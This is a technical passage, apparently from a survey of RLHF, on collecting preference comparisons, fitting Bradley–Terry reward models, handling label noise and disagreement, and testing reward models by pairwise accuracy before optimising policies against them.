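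The base model also affects the margins, because the margin between two responses grows faster with N when more of the base model's responses fall between them in quality. A team can therefore widen the margins it cares about by changing which responses the base model produces. On a safety dataset, where the task is to separate harmful answers from acceptable ones, Pukdee and colleagues got the clearest gain by sampling more low-scoring responses, but sampling more high-scoring ones substantially reduced accuracy. Extra high-scoring responses also reduced accuracy on grade-school math problems, because the useful comparisons were between correct solutions and plausible mistakes.

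These results may not conflict with the finding that the quality of the preferred response matters most, because the two sets of experiments measured different things. Pan and colleagues evaluated a policy trained with DPO, which benefits from good examples to imitate. Pukdee and colleagues evaluated how well a reward model ranks responses, which requires examples across the range of quality it will have to score. They did not train policies against their reward models, so it is unclear how much of the gain in ranking accuracy would carry over to the final policy.

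### Choosing pairs by experimental design

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, treat the choice of pairs as an optimisation problem. They generate a pool of responses for each prompt and look for the distribution $D$ over pairs that gives the best policy after DPO with $n$ labels. They choose all the pairs before any labels arrive, which suits teams that send out annotation work in one batch.

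The criterion combines two matrices. For each pair $e$, let $g(e)$ be the gradient of DPO's implicit reward gap with respect to the policy's parameters $\theta$. The matrix $\Sigma_D$ is the average of $g(e)g(e)^\top$ over the chosen pairs. When the policy is log-linear in known features, it is just $\beta^2$ times the matrix $\Sigma$ from feature-based coverage. The Fisher information $I$ records how much the optimal policy's output changes when its parameters move in each direction. The best design minimises

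$$\operatorname{tr}\!\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{-1}\big),$$

with a pseudoinverse where $\Sigma_D$ has no ordinary inverse.

Suppose, for example, that the optimal policy's responses vary in two unrelated features, with variances of 9 and 1, and each pair differs in only one feature, always by the same amount. If a fraction $p$ of the labels goes to pairs that differ in the first feature, the trace is proportional to $9/p + 1/(1-p)$. An even split gives 20, while the best split, $p = 3/4$, gives 16. The best split therefore achieves the same bound with 20% fewer labels.

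Han and colleagues prove that, once $n$ is large enough, the shortfall in KL-regularised reward is at most a constant times this trace divided by $n$. They also prove a lower bound of the same form for any method that learns from the same design. The shortfall shrinks like $1/n$, faster than the $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the coverage bounds, because the regularised objective is flat near its maximum, so a small parameter error reduces it only in proportion to the square of the error. The criterion depends on the unknown optimal policy, so in practice they substitute the reference policy. The resulting design is provably close to the best one if the two policies are close enough.

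In simulations that satisfied the theory's assumptions, the practical design performed almost as well as the ideal one. With 200 prompts and 16 responses to each, its shortfall was 4% to 44% smaller than that of Dope, an earlier design method, and about 60% smaller than that of a one-batch version of ActiveDPO. Comparing the reference policy's most frequent responses worked poorly, even though this is close to what ordinary sampling does.

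The evidence from real language models is weaker. On film reviews, Han and colleagues trained GPT-2-large with only 175 labels and got more reward for the same KL divergence, both when choosing prompts and when choosing among eight responses to each. On Anthropic's HH data, they chose 50% or 60% of 160,800 existing pairs, and the resulting 2.8-billion-parameter model won more often than one trained on arbitrary pairs, as judged by GPT-4.1. However, half of all possible labels is a large budget, and arbitrary selection is a weak baseline.

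*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that a different active selection rule did not consistently raise win rates above those of random selection. The rule chose the prompts with the most varied responses, and then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. The experiments used online DPO on four models of up to 7 billion parameters, with a fixed label budget and other models providing the labels. Each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long as with random selection.

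Active selection prevented some failures. With Gemma-2B on the harmlessness task, random selection reduced average accuracy on standard benchmarks by 10 to 12 points, depending on the judge, because some runs collapsed. Active selection left accuracy almost unchanged. The difference was much smaller for the other models. With a weak judge, policies could win more than 90% of comparisons while losing over 10 points on the benchmarks, so win rates alone would not have revealed the drop in accuracy.

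This result is evidence against one selection rule, but experimental design remains largely untested. Labels are less informative when the reward gap is large. At a gap of 3, a label carries only about a fifth as much information as one on an evenly matched pair. A rule that selects pairs with large predicted gaps may therefore waste labels. Random selection is still the sensible default until another method beats it on a modern model, with the same number of labels and the same pool of responses.

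Label noise raises the number of comparisons needed. If annotators flip 20% of labels at random, a response that should win 60% of the time wins only 56%. Its margin over an even split falls from 10 percentage points to 6, so detecting it takes about $1/0.6^2$, or 2.8, times as many labels. Knowing who made each label can offset some of this increase. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, models the competence of individual raters when using their old comparisons to start online learning, and reports much lower regret in a simplified linear setting.

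### When preferences do not fit Bradley–Terry

If the Bradley–Terry model is correct and data are unlimited, the mix of compared responses does not affect the fitted reward, as long as every response appears. Otherwise, the mix can change which response comes out on top. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, show this for identity preference optimisation (IPO), a direct method that doesn't assume Bradley–Terry. If both responses in each pair come from a distribution $\mu$, the IPO policy is

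$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_{y'}\mu(y')\,P(y\succ y')\Big).$$

Each response's score is its average win rate against whatever else the team sampled.

Suppose response A beats both B and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 90% of the time. If the three are sampled equally often, A scores 0.57 and B scores 0.60, because B's frequent wins against C raise its score. IPO therefore favours B, although people prefer A to B. If A makes up 60% of the samples, B 30% and C 10%, B's wins against C count for less, and A scores 0.54 while B scores 0.48.

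Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling distribution avoids this problem for every set of preferences. But whenever one response beats all the others, some distribution leads to it being ranked first, and the distributions they construct give more weight to better responses. This supports sampling from a competent model. Under some common preference structures, however, giving more weight to better responses also widens the gaps between the good responses and makes the policy less varied.

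### Sampling again from the improved policy

A second round of labels can compare responses sampled from the policy trained on the first. Kim and colleagues analyse this for DPO with linear features, Bradley–Terry preferences and accurate labels. The first batch must still be about as large as the coverage coefficient $C$, because labellers can only prefer good responses if the batch contains some. Training on that batch moves the policy closer to the optimum, which improves coverage. The next batch is then more informative, and the error shrinks by a constant factor each round.

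In the worst case, a learner that uses only the initial policy's responses needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons to reduce the error in the policy's parameters to $\varepsilon$. On-policy DPO needs about $\max(C, R^2/\varepsilon^2)$ comparisons per round for $\log(R/\varepsilon)$ rounds, where $R$ is an upper bound on the initial distance from the optimum. If we ignore constants and set $C = 2{,}000$, $R = 4$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the first learner needs 200,000 comparisons and the second needs about 8,000. The theory also suggests making the first and last batches the largest, because coverage is worst at the start and precision matters most at the end.

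Kim and colleagues show that two rounds are enough if half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from an experimental design computed in advance. The number of comparisons needed then no longer depends on coverage. But computing the design means optimising over all possible responses to every prompt, which is impractical for free text.

Repeated rounds did better in their experiments, although the comparison is uneven. On a summarisation task, five rounds of on-policy DPO kept improving a 1.4-billion-parameter model, while five passes over the first round's data stopped helping after the first pass. But the on-policy runs used five times as many labelled pairs. In a chat experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, three rounds raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark judged by GPT-4 Turbo, from 32.0% to 45.4%, while off-policy DPO reached 41.3%. A reward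 model labelled the pairs in both experiments, so the extra rounds needed no human labelling.

Repeated rounds can also become unstable. Chen and colleagues study a loop in which a share $\lambda$ of the samples comes from the current policy, and a parameter $\alpha$ controls how far the reference policy follows it. Suppose three responses form a cycle, each beating the next with probability $\tfrac12 + a$. The policy keeps oscillating if

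$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1.$$

With 70% win rates, a fixed reference policy and $\beta = 0.1$, fully on-policy sampling gives a value of 1.33, and the policy oscillates without ever settling. Taking half the samples from a fixed source reduces the value to 0.33, and the oscillations die out if the policy starts near the balanced solution.

If preferences are consistent and the reference policy always moves to the latest policy, the probability of the top response approaches 100%. A fixed reference prevents this collapse, though the policy still becomes more concentrated as $\lambda/\beta$ grows. Chen and colleagues saw both effects when they simulated the loop on sets of four responses, using preferences derived from human ratings. They did not train language models this way.

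Kim and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the reference policy by a different argument. REBEL, a method that fits the policy to differences in reward, uses the previous policy as the reference for each update, so $K$ rounds multiply the effect of the reward by $K$. In their chat experiment, REBEL's win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. With a correction for the accumulated reward, it kept rising, to 44.1%. A team that collects data in rounds should therefore keep the original reference policy or correct for the accumulated reward, and should also include some responses from a fixed source.

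### Reusing imperfect reward models

Many teams already have reward models built for a related task or another language. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, give a reason to use them as a source of responses. Let $C(\pi^*;\pi)$ be the coverage coefficient of the optimal policy when $\pi$ generates the data, and let rewards lie between 0 and $R$. For policies whose log probability ratios to the reference stay within $R/\beta$, as the optimal policy's do,

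$$C(\pi^*;\pi) \;\le\; 1 + \kappa\!\left(e^{2R/\beta}\right)\frac{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)}{\beta}, \qquad \kappa(z) = \frac{(z-1)^2}{z-1-\log z}.$$

Here $J$ is again true reward minus the KL penalty. Because of the penalty, a policy with nearly optimal $J$ must cover the optimal policy well. Without it, one policy could always give one response and another policy could always give a different response of nearly equal quality, so neither would cover the other at all.

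A reward model can be useful even when it is wrong. A team can train one policy against each available reward model, find which policy people like best, and have people compare its responses. The new labels can then correct the old reward model's mistakes.

The guarantee is strong only when the KL penalty is strong. With $R = 1$, $\beta = 1$ and a shortfall of 0.1, the bound on the coefficient is about 1.9. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 raises the bound to nearly 500 million, which is no better than the limit already implied by the bounded probability ratios. At the penalty strengths common in practice, the result is a reason to try good policies first, but it doesn't guarantee coverage.

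Huang and colleagues tested a version that picks the source policy by its win rate against the policy in training. They fine-tuned an 80-million-parameter T5 model to summarise news articles, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. The imperfect sources were two text-similarity scores and two larger T5 models. After three rounds, the policy won 54.0% of comparisons against ordinary iterative DPO and 50.6% against a policy that had used the best source throughout. The method found a good source without advance information about which was best, and it returned to the policy's own samples once they were better. The gains are modest and the model is tiny. Win rates are also an imperfect guide, since a very low win rate against a near-optimal policy implies poor coverage but a high one doesn't prove good coverage.

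### When no further labels can be had

A team with a fixed set of human-labelled pairs can still generate new responses and have a reward model label them. Xiong and colleagues call this pseudo-labelling and report that it improves on DPO trained only on the original pairs. The policy can then learn from responses like its own, but the new labels add no information about what people want, and they reproduce the reward model's errors, such as any tendency to overrate long answers.

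When a reward model provides the labels, its scores are more useful than simulated votes, because turning a score gap into a single winner discards the size of the gap and adds random noise. Kim and colleagues instead train the policy to match the reward model's predicted preference probabilities on fresh responses. They prove that the error falls as $1/n$ in the number of generated pairs, compared with $1/\sqrt{n}$ for on-policy DPO, until it reaches a floor set by the reward model's error. In their chat experiment, three rounds of this method reached a win rate of 44.0%, compared with 36.5% for the off-policy version.

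Only outside information can lower that floor. An existing reward model trained on other people's comparisons may supply some, and the team can check that model against its own held-out labels. Discarding stored pairs is harder to justify. Han and colleagues showed that a well-chosen half of the HH data beats an arbitrary half, but not that it beats the full set. Once a team has paid for the labels, selecting among them mainly saves computing time.

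## Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Once a team has its labels, it usually fits the reward model by maximum likelihood, using the Bradley–Terry loss. It also has to make other choices, such as the form of the loss, the size of the network and when to stop training, but none of these can recover information that the comparisons lack.

### What the labels determine

Because the loss depends only on score gaps, maximum likelihood can at best recover the true reward plus an unknown constant for each prompt. It can recover the gap between two responses only if a chain of comparisons connects them. Suppose annotators compare response A with B, and C with D, but make no other comparisons. Adding 10 to the scores of both C and D changes no predicted label, so the data don't determine the gap between A and C. A few comparisons of B with C would make it possible to estimate that gap.

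A linear reward $r = \theta\cdot\phi$ has the same limitation, which feature-based coverage quantifies. For example, if the two responses in every pair have the same length, the labels don't determine the weight on length. A neural network will still score longer answers, but those scores reflect its starting weights and architecture.

### How fast the error shrinks

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the error for linear rewards with $d$ known features. Let $B$ be the maximum length of the weight vector and $R$ the largest reward gap the model allows. For any $\lambda > 0$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

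$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}, \qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{R}+e^{-R}},$$

where $C$ is a universal constant. (The paper sets $R = LB$ for pairs and $2LB$ for rankings, where $L$ is the maximum length of a feature vector. Rewards between $-LB$ and $LB$ can differ by $2LB$, so the larger value is the safe one.)

The norm $\|v\|_\Sigma=\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma v}$ is weighted by the data through $\Sigma$, the matrix of feature differences from feature-based coverage. $\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_\Sigma$ is therefore the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward gap over the pairs in the dataset. If no pair varies in some direction, $\Sigma$ gives that direction no weight. The $\lambda$ term adds a little, but the bound in that direction is still no tighter than the limit $B$ already implies.

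The factor $\gamma$ is the slope of the logistic curve at the largest gap, where labels carry little information. Since $1/\gamma^2$ is about 490 for $R=3$ and 164,000 for $R=6$, it implies that doubling the range multiplies the comparisons required by about 335. This is an overestimate, since standard large-sample theory for logistic regression has $1/\gamma$ in place of $1/\gamma^2$. That reduces the multiplier to 18, and even 18 assumes that every pair has the widest possible gap.

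The bound is also too loose for planning. With 4,096 features, 100,000 comparisons, $R=3$ and $C=1$, it allows a typical error of 4.5 in a gap that cannot exceed 3. It is still useful for showing that the error falls like $\sqrt{d/n}$, and only in directions the comparisons cover. A small error in this norm does not guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues show that a policy that greedily maximizes the fitted reward can fail, and they propose a pessimistic method to address this.

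### A fit in which one response is compared once

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) illustrate the problem in *Iterative Data Smoothing* with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare A with B 1,000 times and A with C once.

Suppose A wins 731 of its 1,000 comparisons with B, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The fitted gap between their scores is $\log(731/269) = 1.00$, with a standard error of $\sqrt{1/731+1/269} = 0.07$. C is compared only once, with A, and wins with probability 27%. If C wins, the likelihood keeps rising as C's score rises, so its fitted score is infinite. If A wins, C's fitted score is minus infinity.

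The table shows the gaps when C wins, for different ways of restraining the fit. The penalty is half the squared gap, which is equivalent to a normal prior on each gap with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The ranges are approximate 95% intervals.

| Fit | A minus B | A minus C |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1.00 ± 0.14 | −∞ |
| Gaps limited to 3 | 1.00 ± 0.14 | −3 |
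| Penalty on squared gaps | 0.99 ± 0.14 | −0.40 ± 1.76 |
| One pass of gradient descent from zero, step size 0.01 | about 1.0 | about 0.5 |

With the penalty, C's gap is more than 12 times as uncertain as B's. Optimising a policy against the fitted score alone doesn't account for this uncertainty. If the reference policy gives each response a third of the time and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimised policy gives C 98% of the time, and the average true reward falls from 0.33 to 0.02. About 80 comparisons between A and C would reduce the standard error of C's gap to 0.25.

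The mistake has little effect on the data-weighted norm. A fit that puts C three points above A gets that gap wrong by four points, but averaging this one error over 1,001 comparisons gives a root-mean-square error of only 0.13.

### Early stopping and limits on the scores

One pass over the data works well in this example because each comparison changes the scores only slightly. A thousand comparisons are enough to separate A's score from B's, while C's lucky win changes C's score by less than 0.01. After many more passes, C's score would exceed A's.

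Large networks reach that stage much sooner because they can memorise individual pairs. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on its language model, describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" when the reward model saw the same data a second time. The team therefore trained for one pass on a large dataset and then on about 350,000 better examples. They also used soft labels, which give a target probability instead of a winner. The target was 0.999 for the most reliable pairs and 0.5 for reliable ties. A target of 0.999 corresponds to a gap of 6.9 between the two scores, so training moves the gap toward a finite value.

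*Iterative Data Smoothing* produces soft labels automatically by moving every label part of the way towards the model's current prediction after each pass. Zhu and colleagues prove that, when responses share no features, this method learns the preferences for frequently compared pairs and largely ignores rarely compared ones. They also report better reward models in neural-network experiments.

Validation loss is a poor guide to whether a reward model will avoid over-optimisation, because a few badly scored responses hardly affect the average loss but an optimiser will find them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trained 44-million-parameter reward models for five passes and found little difference in their validation losses. The model with the highest loss did not suffer over-optimisation, while others with lower losses did.

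Other methods change the loss to limit the scores:

- *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a KL penalty towards a prior and proves that the loss on each example then has a single, finite minimum.
- *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) recommends adaptive margins, which require a wider gap where the preference seems stronger. It found that they helped on almost all preference data.
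- *When Distance Distracts* (2025) proposes a normalised loss called NormBT. With a linear output layer, a pair's gradient is proportional to the difference between the two responses' internal representations. Two long answers that differ in one crucial fact may therefore produce only a small update, even when the model ranks them wrongly.

Finite scores are useful, but the table shows that they can still be badly wrong. Changing the score from −∞ to −0.40 did not stop the policy from choosing C.

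### Pairwise or pointwise losses

When a dataset contains numerical ratings, a team can fit each rating separately or fit the differences between ratings for the same prompt. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) analyse this choice for squared-error losses. They assume that the reward is $f^*(x,y)+b^*(x)$, where the model can represent $f^*$ but perhaps not $b^*$. For example, $b^*$ might be high for an easy prompt because every answer to it gets a high rating.

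A pointwise loss has to account for $b^*$, although $b^*$ doesn't affect which answer is best. When the model can't represent $b^*$, Lee and colleagues' bound on the pointwise error contains a term that doesn't shrink with more data. The pairwise bound has no such term because taking differences cancels $b^*$. But taking differences also discards information. If 2% of responses have a feature that the others lack, only about 4% of random pairs show its effect, whereas a correctly specified pointwise model may learn from every rating. Lee and colleagues prove that, for linear rewards, neither loss is always better.

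Their experiments show the same trade-off. In a simulation with 200 prompts and eight responses to each, the pointwise loss did better when there was no prompt-only term, but the pairwise loss did better once that term was large enough. They then trained linear scorers on Llama-3.2-3B representations of responses to 800 prompts, with three existing reward models providing the ratings. For all three, the pairwise loss had clearly lower regret once each prompt had at least 64 rated responses. With 512, its regret was 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0% lower than that of the pointwise loss.

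Human datasets rarely have close to 64 rated responses per prompt, so these gains mainly apply to ratings from AI models. When people only pick the response they prefer, there are no ratings to fit, and Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same trade-off holds for the logistic loss. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) shows that accurate scores for individual responses guarantee accurate gaps between them, since the pairwise error is at most a constant times the error in individual scores. The converse is false because accurate gaps don't determine the overall level of the scores for each prompt.

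### Ranking several responses at once

An annotator may rank $K$ responses instead of choosing between two. The usual extension of Bradley–Terry is the Plackett–Luce model, in which the annotator repeatedly picks the best remaining response. The probability of the ranking $y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_K$ is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

A team can maximise this likelihood directly or split the ranking into its $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and use the ordinary loss. Splitting treats related pairs as independent and so "discards the joint structure of the ranking" (*Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, 2026).

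Zhu and colleagues prove that both methods converge under the Plackett–Luce model and that the full likelihood has lower variance in large samples. Their finite-sample error bound for the full likelihood has an extra factor of $K^2$, which they attribute to a loose proof. In simulations with three features and up to 500 rankings, the full likelihood was more accurate, by a larger margin for $K=9$ than for $K=4$.

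When responses are of equal quality and the sample is large, splitting requires $4(K+1)(K-H_K)/(3K(K-1))$ times as many rankings for the same precision, where $H_K = 1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1K$. This is 6% more rankings for $K=4$, 14% more for $K=9$, and never more than a third more. The choice of loss therefore matters little if the model is correct.

Treating the split pairs as independent evidence is a bigger mistake. Under the same assumption, one ranking is worth $2(K-H_K)$ independent comparisons. A ranking of four items splits into 6 pairs but is worth only 3.8 comparisons, and a ranking of nine splits into 36 pairs but is worth only 12.3. Long rankings are also hard for people to produce, and Zhu and colleagues cite advice to ask for no more than seven items.

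### Model size and starting weights

Larger reward models are usually, but not always, more accurate. *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese reward models, found that accuracy rose substantially as the underlying Qwen-2.5 model grew from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It found no significant difference between starting from a pretrained model and starting from one already tuned to follow instructions. In contrast, *RM-R1* (2025) points to two families of reward models in which versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters beat versions with 20 or 27 billion. Its own models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, gained more from training as they grew from 7 to 32 billion parameters.

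The benefit of a larger reward model depends on what it has to judge. *WorldPM* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million preferences from public forums. Larger models were better at detecting deceptive answers, and the largest ones improved on questions with definite answers. Performance on subjective preferences showed no trend with size, perhaps because people disagree about taste and a larger model can't resolve that disagreement.

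The source of the comparisons can matter as much as the network. Pukdee and colleagues kept the network fixed and trained a linear output layer on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. Accuracy on UltraFeedback's test pairs was 82% when the training pairs also came from UltraFeedback, 78% when they came from SHP, 75% for PKU-SafeRLHF and 74% for HH-RLHF. PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF concentrate on safety, while UltraFeedback covers general instructions.

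### Corrections for wrong labels

Suppose annotators reverse a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels at random. The observed win rate is then $(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon(1-p)$, where $p$ is the true win rate. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, true reward gaps of 1, 3 and 6 appear as 0.57, 1.22 and 1.38. Each pair keeps its order, but the large gaps shrink most, so the observed gaps no longer add up as Bradley–Terry requires.

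If the team knows $\varepsilon$, it can remove the bias. Let $\ell(\Delta) = -\log\sigma(\Delta)$ be the ordinary loss when the labelled winner leads by $\Delta$. The corrected loss is

$$\tilde\ell(\Delta)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

$\tilde\ell$ equals the loss on the correct label when averaged over random reversals. It doesn't restore the lost information, so the team still needs about 2.8 times as many labels at this noise level, as calculated earlier.

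Label smoothing looks similar but pulls scores together by minimising $(1-\varepsilon)\ell(\Delta)+\varepsilon\ell(-\Delta)$. Even if every annotator prefers the same answer, smoothing with $\varepsilon=0.2$ limits the score gap to 1.39. This protects against memorising labels but understates clear preferences. *Secrets of RLHF Part II* found that smoothing labels or reversing suspect ones improved results, provided the team could identify the noisy pairs accurately.

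Real mistakes are more common on difficult pairs, so *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the reversal rate vary with the example and estimates it along with the reward. The labels alone don't determine both. A 60% win rate could mean a true rate of 60% with no reversals, or a true rate of 70% with a quarter of the labels reversed. The method therefore has to assume which kinds of examples are more likely to be mislabeled, and its results depend on how accurate that assumption is.

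Noise that follows the Bradley–Terry model needs no correction. Aouad and colleagues sampled 300,000 labels from this model, and 33.6% of them favoured the answer with the lower true reward. The best achievable reward still grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$ with the number of comparisons $M$. This curve explained about 95% of the variation, compared with 99% without noise. These percentages measure how well the curve fits, not how much the noise lowered the reward.

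### When no score fits the preferences

If preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, maximum likelihood finds the closest Bradley–Terry approximation. Pukdee and colleagues show that the expected loss is a constant plus the average KL divergence between the true and fitted preference probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compare it. The fit therefore depends on which pairs annotators compare, as it does for IPO.

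In the earlier IPO example, A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. With equal numbers of each comparison, the Bradley–Terry scores are 1.03 for A, 1.17 for B and 0 for C. Like IPO, the fit ranks responses by average win rate when the data are balanced, so it favours B. If annotators compare A with B ten times as often as the other pairs, the scores become 1.27 for A and 0.94 for B, and A comes first. More labels in the same proportions only make these estimates more precise.

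Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives an exact test for whether scores can represent a set of preferences. They can if and only if the log odds of the comparisons, $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, sum to zero around every cycle, such as A against B, B against C and C against A. Here the sum is $0.41+2.20-0.41 = 2.20$, so the preferences fail the test even though they give a consistent ranking, in which A beats B, B beats C and A beats C.

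Limited attention can produce this pattern even when everyone agrees on the underlying values. In Xing's model, the log odds equal the reward gap multiplied by how easily annotators notice it, plus any default tendency. If B's advantage over C is obvious but A's advantage over C takes careful reading, the votes can look like those in the example. A near-even vote may therefore mean that two answers are equally good or that annotators missed an important difference. When the noticed part of a gap is small, halving attention quadruples the number of labels needed to tell which answer is better.

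More data reduced only part of the error in a simulation by Pukdee and colleagues. They compared preferences that fit the model with altered preferences that had the same best-fitting scores. Increasing the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072 reduced the average error in predicted preference probabilities from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the preferences that fit the model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 for the altered ones. In both cases, the fitted scores approached the best-fitting scores.

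Evidence from real votes suggests that the average misfit can be small. Xing analysed 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare anonymous models. The part of the log odds that no set of scores could represent was 4.2% of the total, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise. The excess is statistically significant, but the best set of scores lost only about 0.001 bits per vote after allowing for noise. These votes pool many prompts and users, which can itself create cycles. They also compare whole models, and the fit could be much worse for comparisons between individual answers to a difficult prompt.

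Disagreement between groups causes a more practical problem. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a detailed answer by 3 points and the other 40% prefer a brief one by 3 points. The detailed answer wins 59% of the pooled votes, so its fitted lead is only 0.37. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often, optimisation with $\beta=0.1$ raises the probability of the detailed answer to 97.5%. The fitted reward thus represents a slight preference that almost no annotator holds, and the optimised policy rarely gives the answer that the minority prefers.

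Fitting a separate reward for each group avoids the compromise but divides the data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) applies Zhu and colleagues' error bound to each group, so the bound for a group that supplies 5% of the labels is about 4.5 times as large as the bound for the full dataset. In the paper's film-review experiment, separate models came close to serving both groups equally only when the minority made up about 20% of the data. The paper's method instead learns common features from all groups and separate weights for each, which raised win rates by up to 20% over separate models.

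This approach requires knowing which group each annotator belongs to. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise labels alone cannot identify hidden types of annotator and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. The need to identify these types is a better reason to collect rankings than the small gain in precision.

A team can also drop the single score and train a model to predict each pairwise preference directly. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that methods that handle cycles this way effectively give up reward modelling. These methods can reproduce cyclic votes, but Xing points out that even accurate predictions of the votes don't show what annotators would have preferred with more time or better information.

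## Testing a reward model before optimising against it

The most reliable way to test a reward model is to train a policy against it and have people judge the result, but this takes a full training run for each candidate. Teams therefore look for a quicker measurement that predicts how good the trained policy will be. They usually use pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score.

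A reward model that scores responses at random agrees with 50% of preference labels on average. Even the true reward would agree with fewer than 100%, because labels are noisy. If every pair has a true reward gap of 1, the Bradley–Terry model implies that the true reward agrees with only 73% of labels. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena. The most accurate one agreed with 66.6% of the votes, and a group of language models acting as judges reached 68.6%. An accuracy between 60% and 70% can therefore be close to the best achievable.

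### When the more accurate model gives the worse policy

Accuracy counts every pair equally, however much harm a mistake would do. Consider a prompt with three possible responses and two candidate reward models.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| True reward | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Model A's score | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Model B's score | 1.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |

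Suppose each test pair consists of two distinct responses drawn from the reference policy. About 96% of the pairs compare response 1 with response 2, because the policy rarely produces response 3. Model A ranks responses 1 and 2 in the wrong order but gets every other pair right, so it is about 4% accurate. Model B overrates only response 3 and is about 96% accurate. Yet a policy that always gives the response A scores highest loses 0.1 of true reward compared with the best response, while a policy that always gives the response B scores highest loses 1.0.

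The damage depends on how hard the team optimises. If each model picks the best of $n = 4$ responses from the reference policy, response 3 is rarely among them, and model B's picks have an average true reward of 0.955, against 0.907 for model A's. With $n = 32$, response 3 is among them 28% of the time, and B's average falls to 0.725 while A's is 0.900. B is better up to $n = 10$, and A is better from $n = 11$. The models are the same in both cases, so no single accuracy figure could identify the better one at both values of $n$.

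Making response 3 rarer improves B's test result. At a reference probability of one in 10,000, B is 99.96% accurate, but the response it scores highest is still worthless. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2024) makes the general point that a reward model can have a small training error and still lead to high regret. By the coverage bound, ruling this out for a response with reference probability $p$ requires a root-mean-square error on the data much smaller than $\sqrt{p}$. For long text, many possible responses are so rare that no realistic test set can establish that the error is small enough.

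### How well accuracy has predicted results

Accuracy works best as a test when the reward model only chooses among samples from a fixed policy. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most with one correct response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores about 25%. They used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on tasks such as maths, coding and factual questions. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks.

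*Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) found much the same when it reanalysed Frick and colleagues' data, in which 14 reward models each chose among 32 answers on five benchmarks. Pairwise accuracy predicted the models' ranking by actual regret better than the other statistics the paper reports, with a median rank correlation of 0.86. But pairwise accuracy guaranteed almost nothing about the worst case. In 30 of the 70 combinations of model and benchmark, the reward model did worse than a rule that always picked the answer with the same sample number, with that number chosen in hindsight.

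Frick and colleagues went further and trained policies using nine popular reward models. Each reward model scored 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, they labelled the top-scoring response as preferred and a random other response as rejected. They then used DPO to train one policy per reward model, so the nine policies differed only in the reward model used. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 blind votes on these policies and three unmodified models.

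The choice of reward model mattered, with the best policy scoring 1216 on the site's scale, the starting model 1178 and the worst policy 1172. Four of the nine reward models, including the largest at 340 billion parameters, gave no detectable improvement. Accuracy on human votes predicted these results best, with a correlation of 0.77. Using a reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories instead of its average accuracy raised the correlation to 0.80, perhaps because training exploits any weak spot. How well a reward model ranked whole language models had almost no predictive value, and scores on the original RewardBench, then the standard test, were negatively correlated with the results.

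These correlations are less certain than they look. With nine policies, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and Frick and colleagues compared many metrics and categories before identifying the best. They also note that they used one base model and DPO, and that a reward model may need different qualities for PPO.

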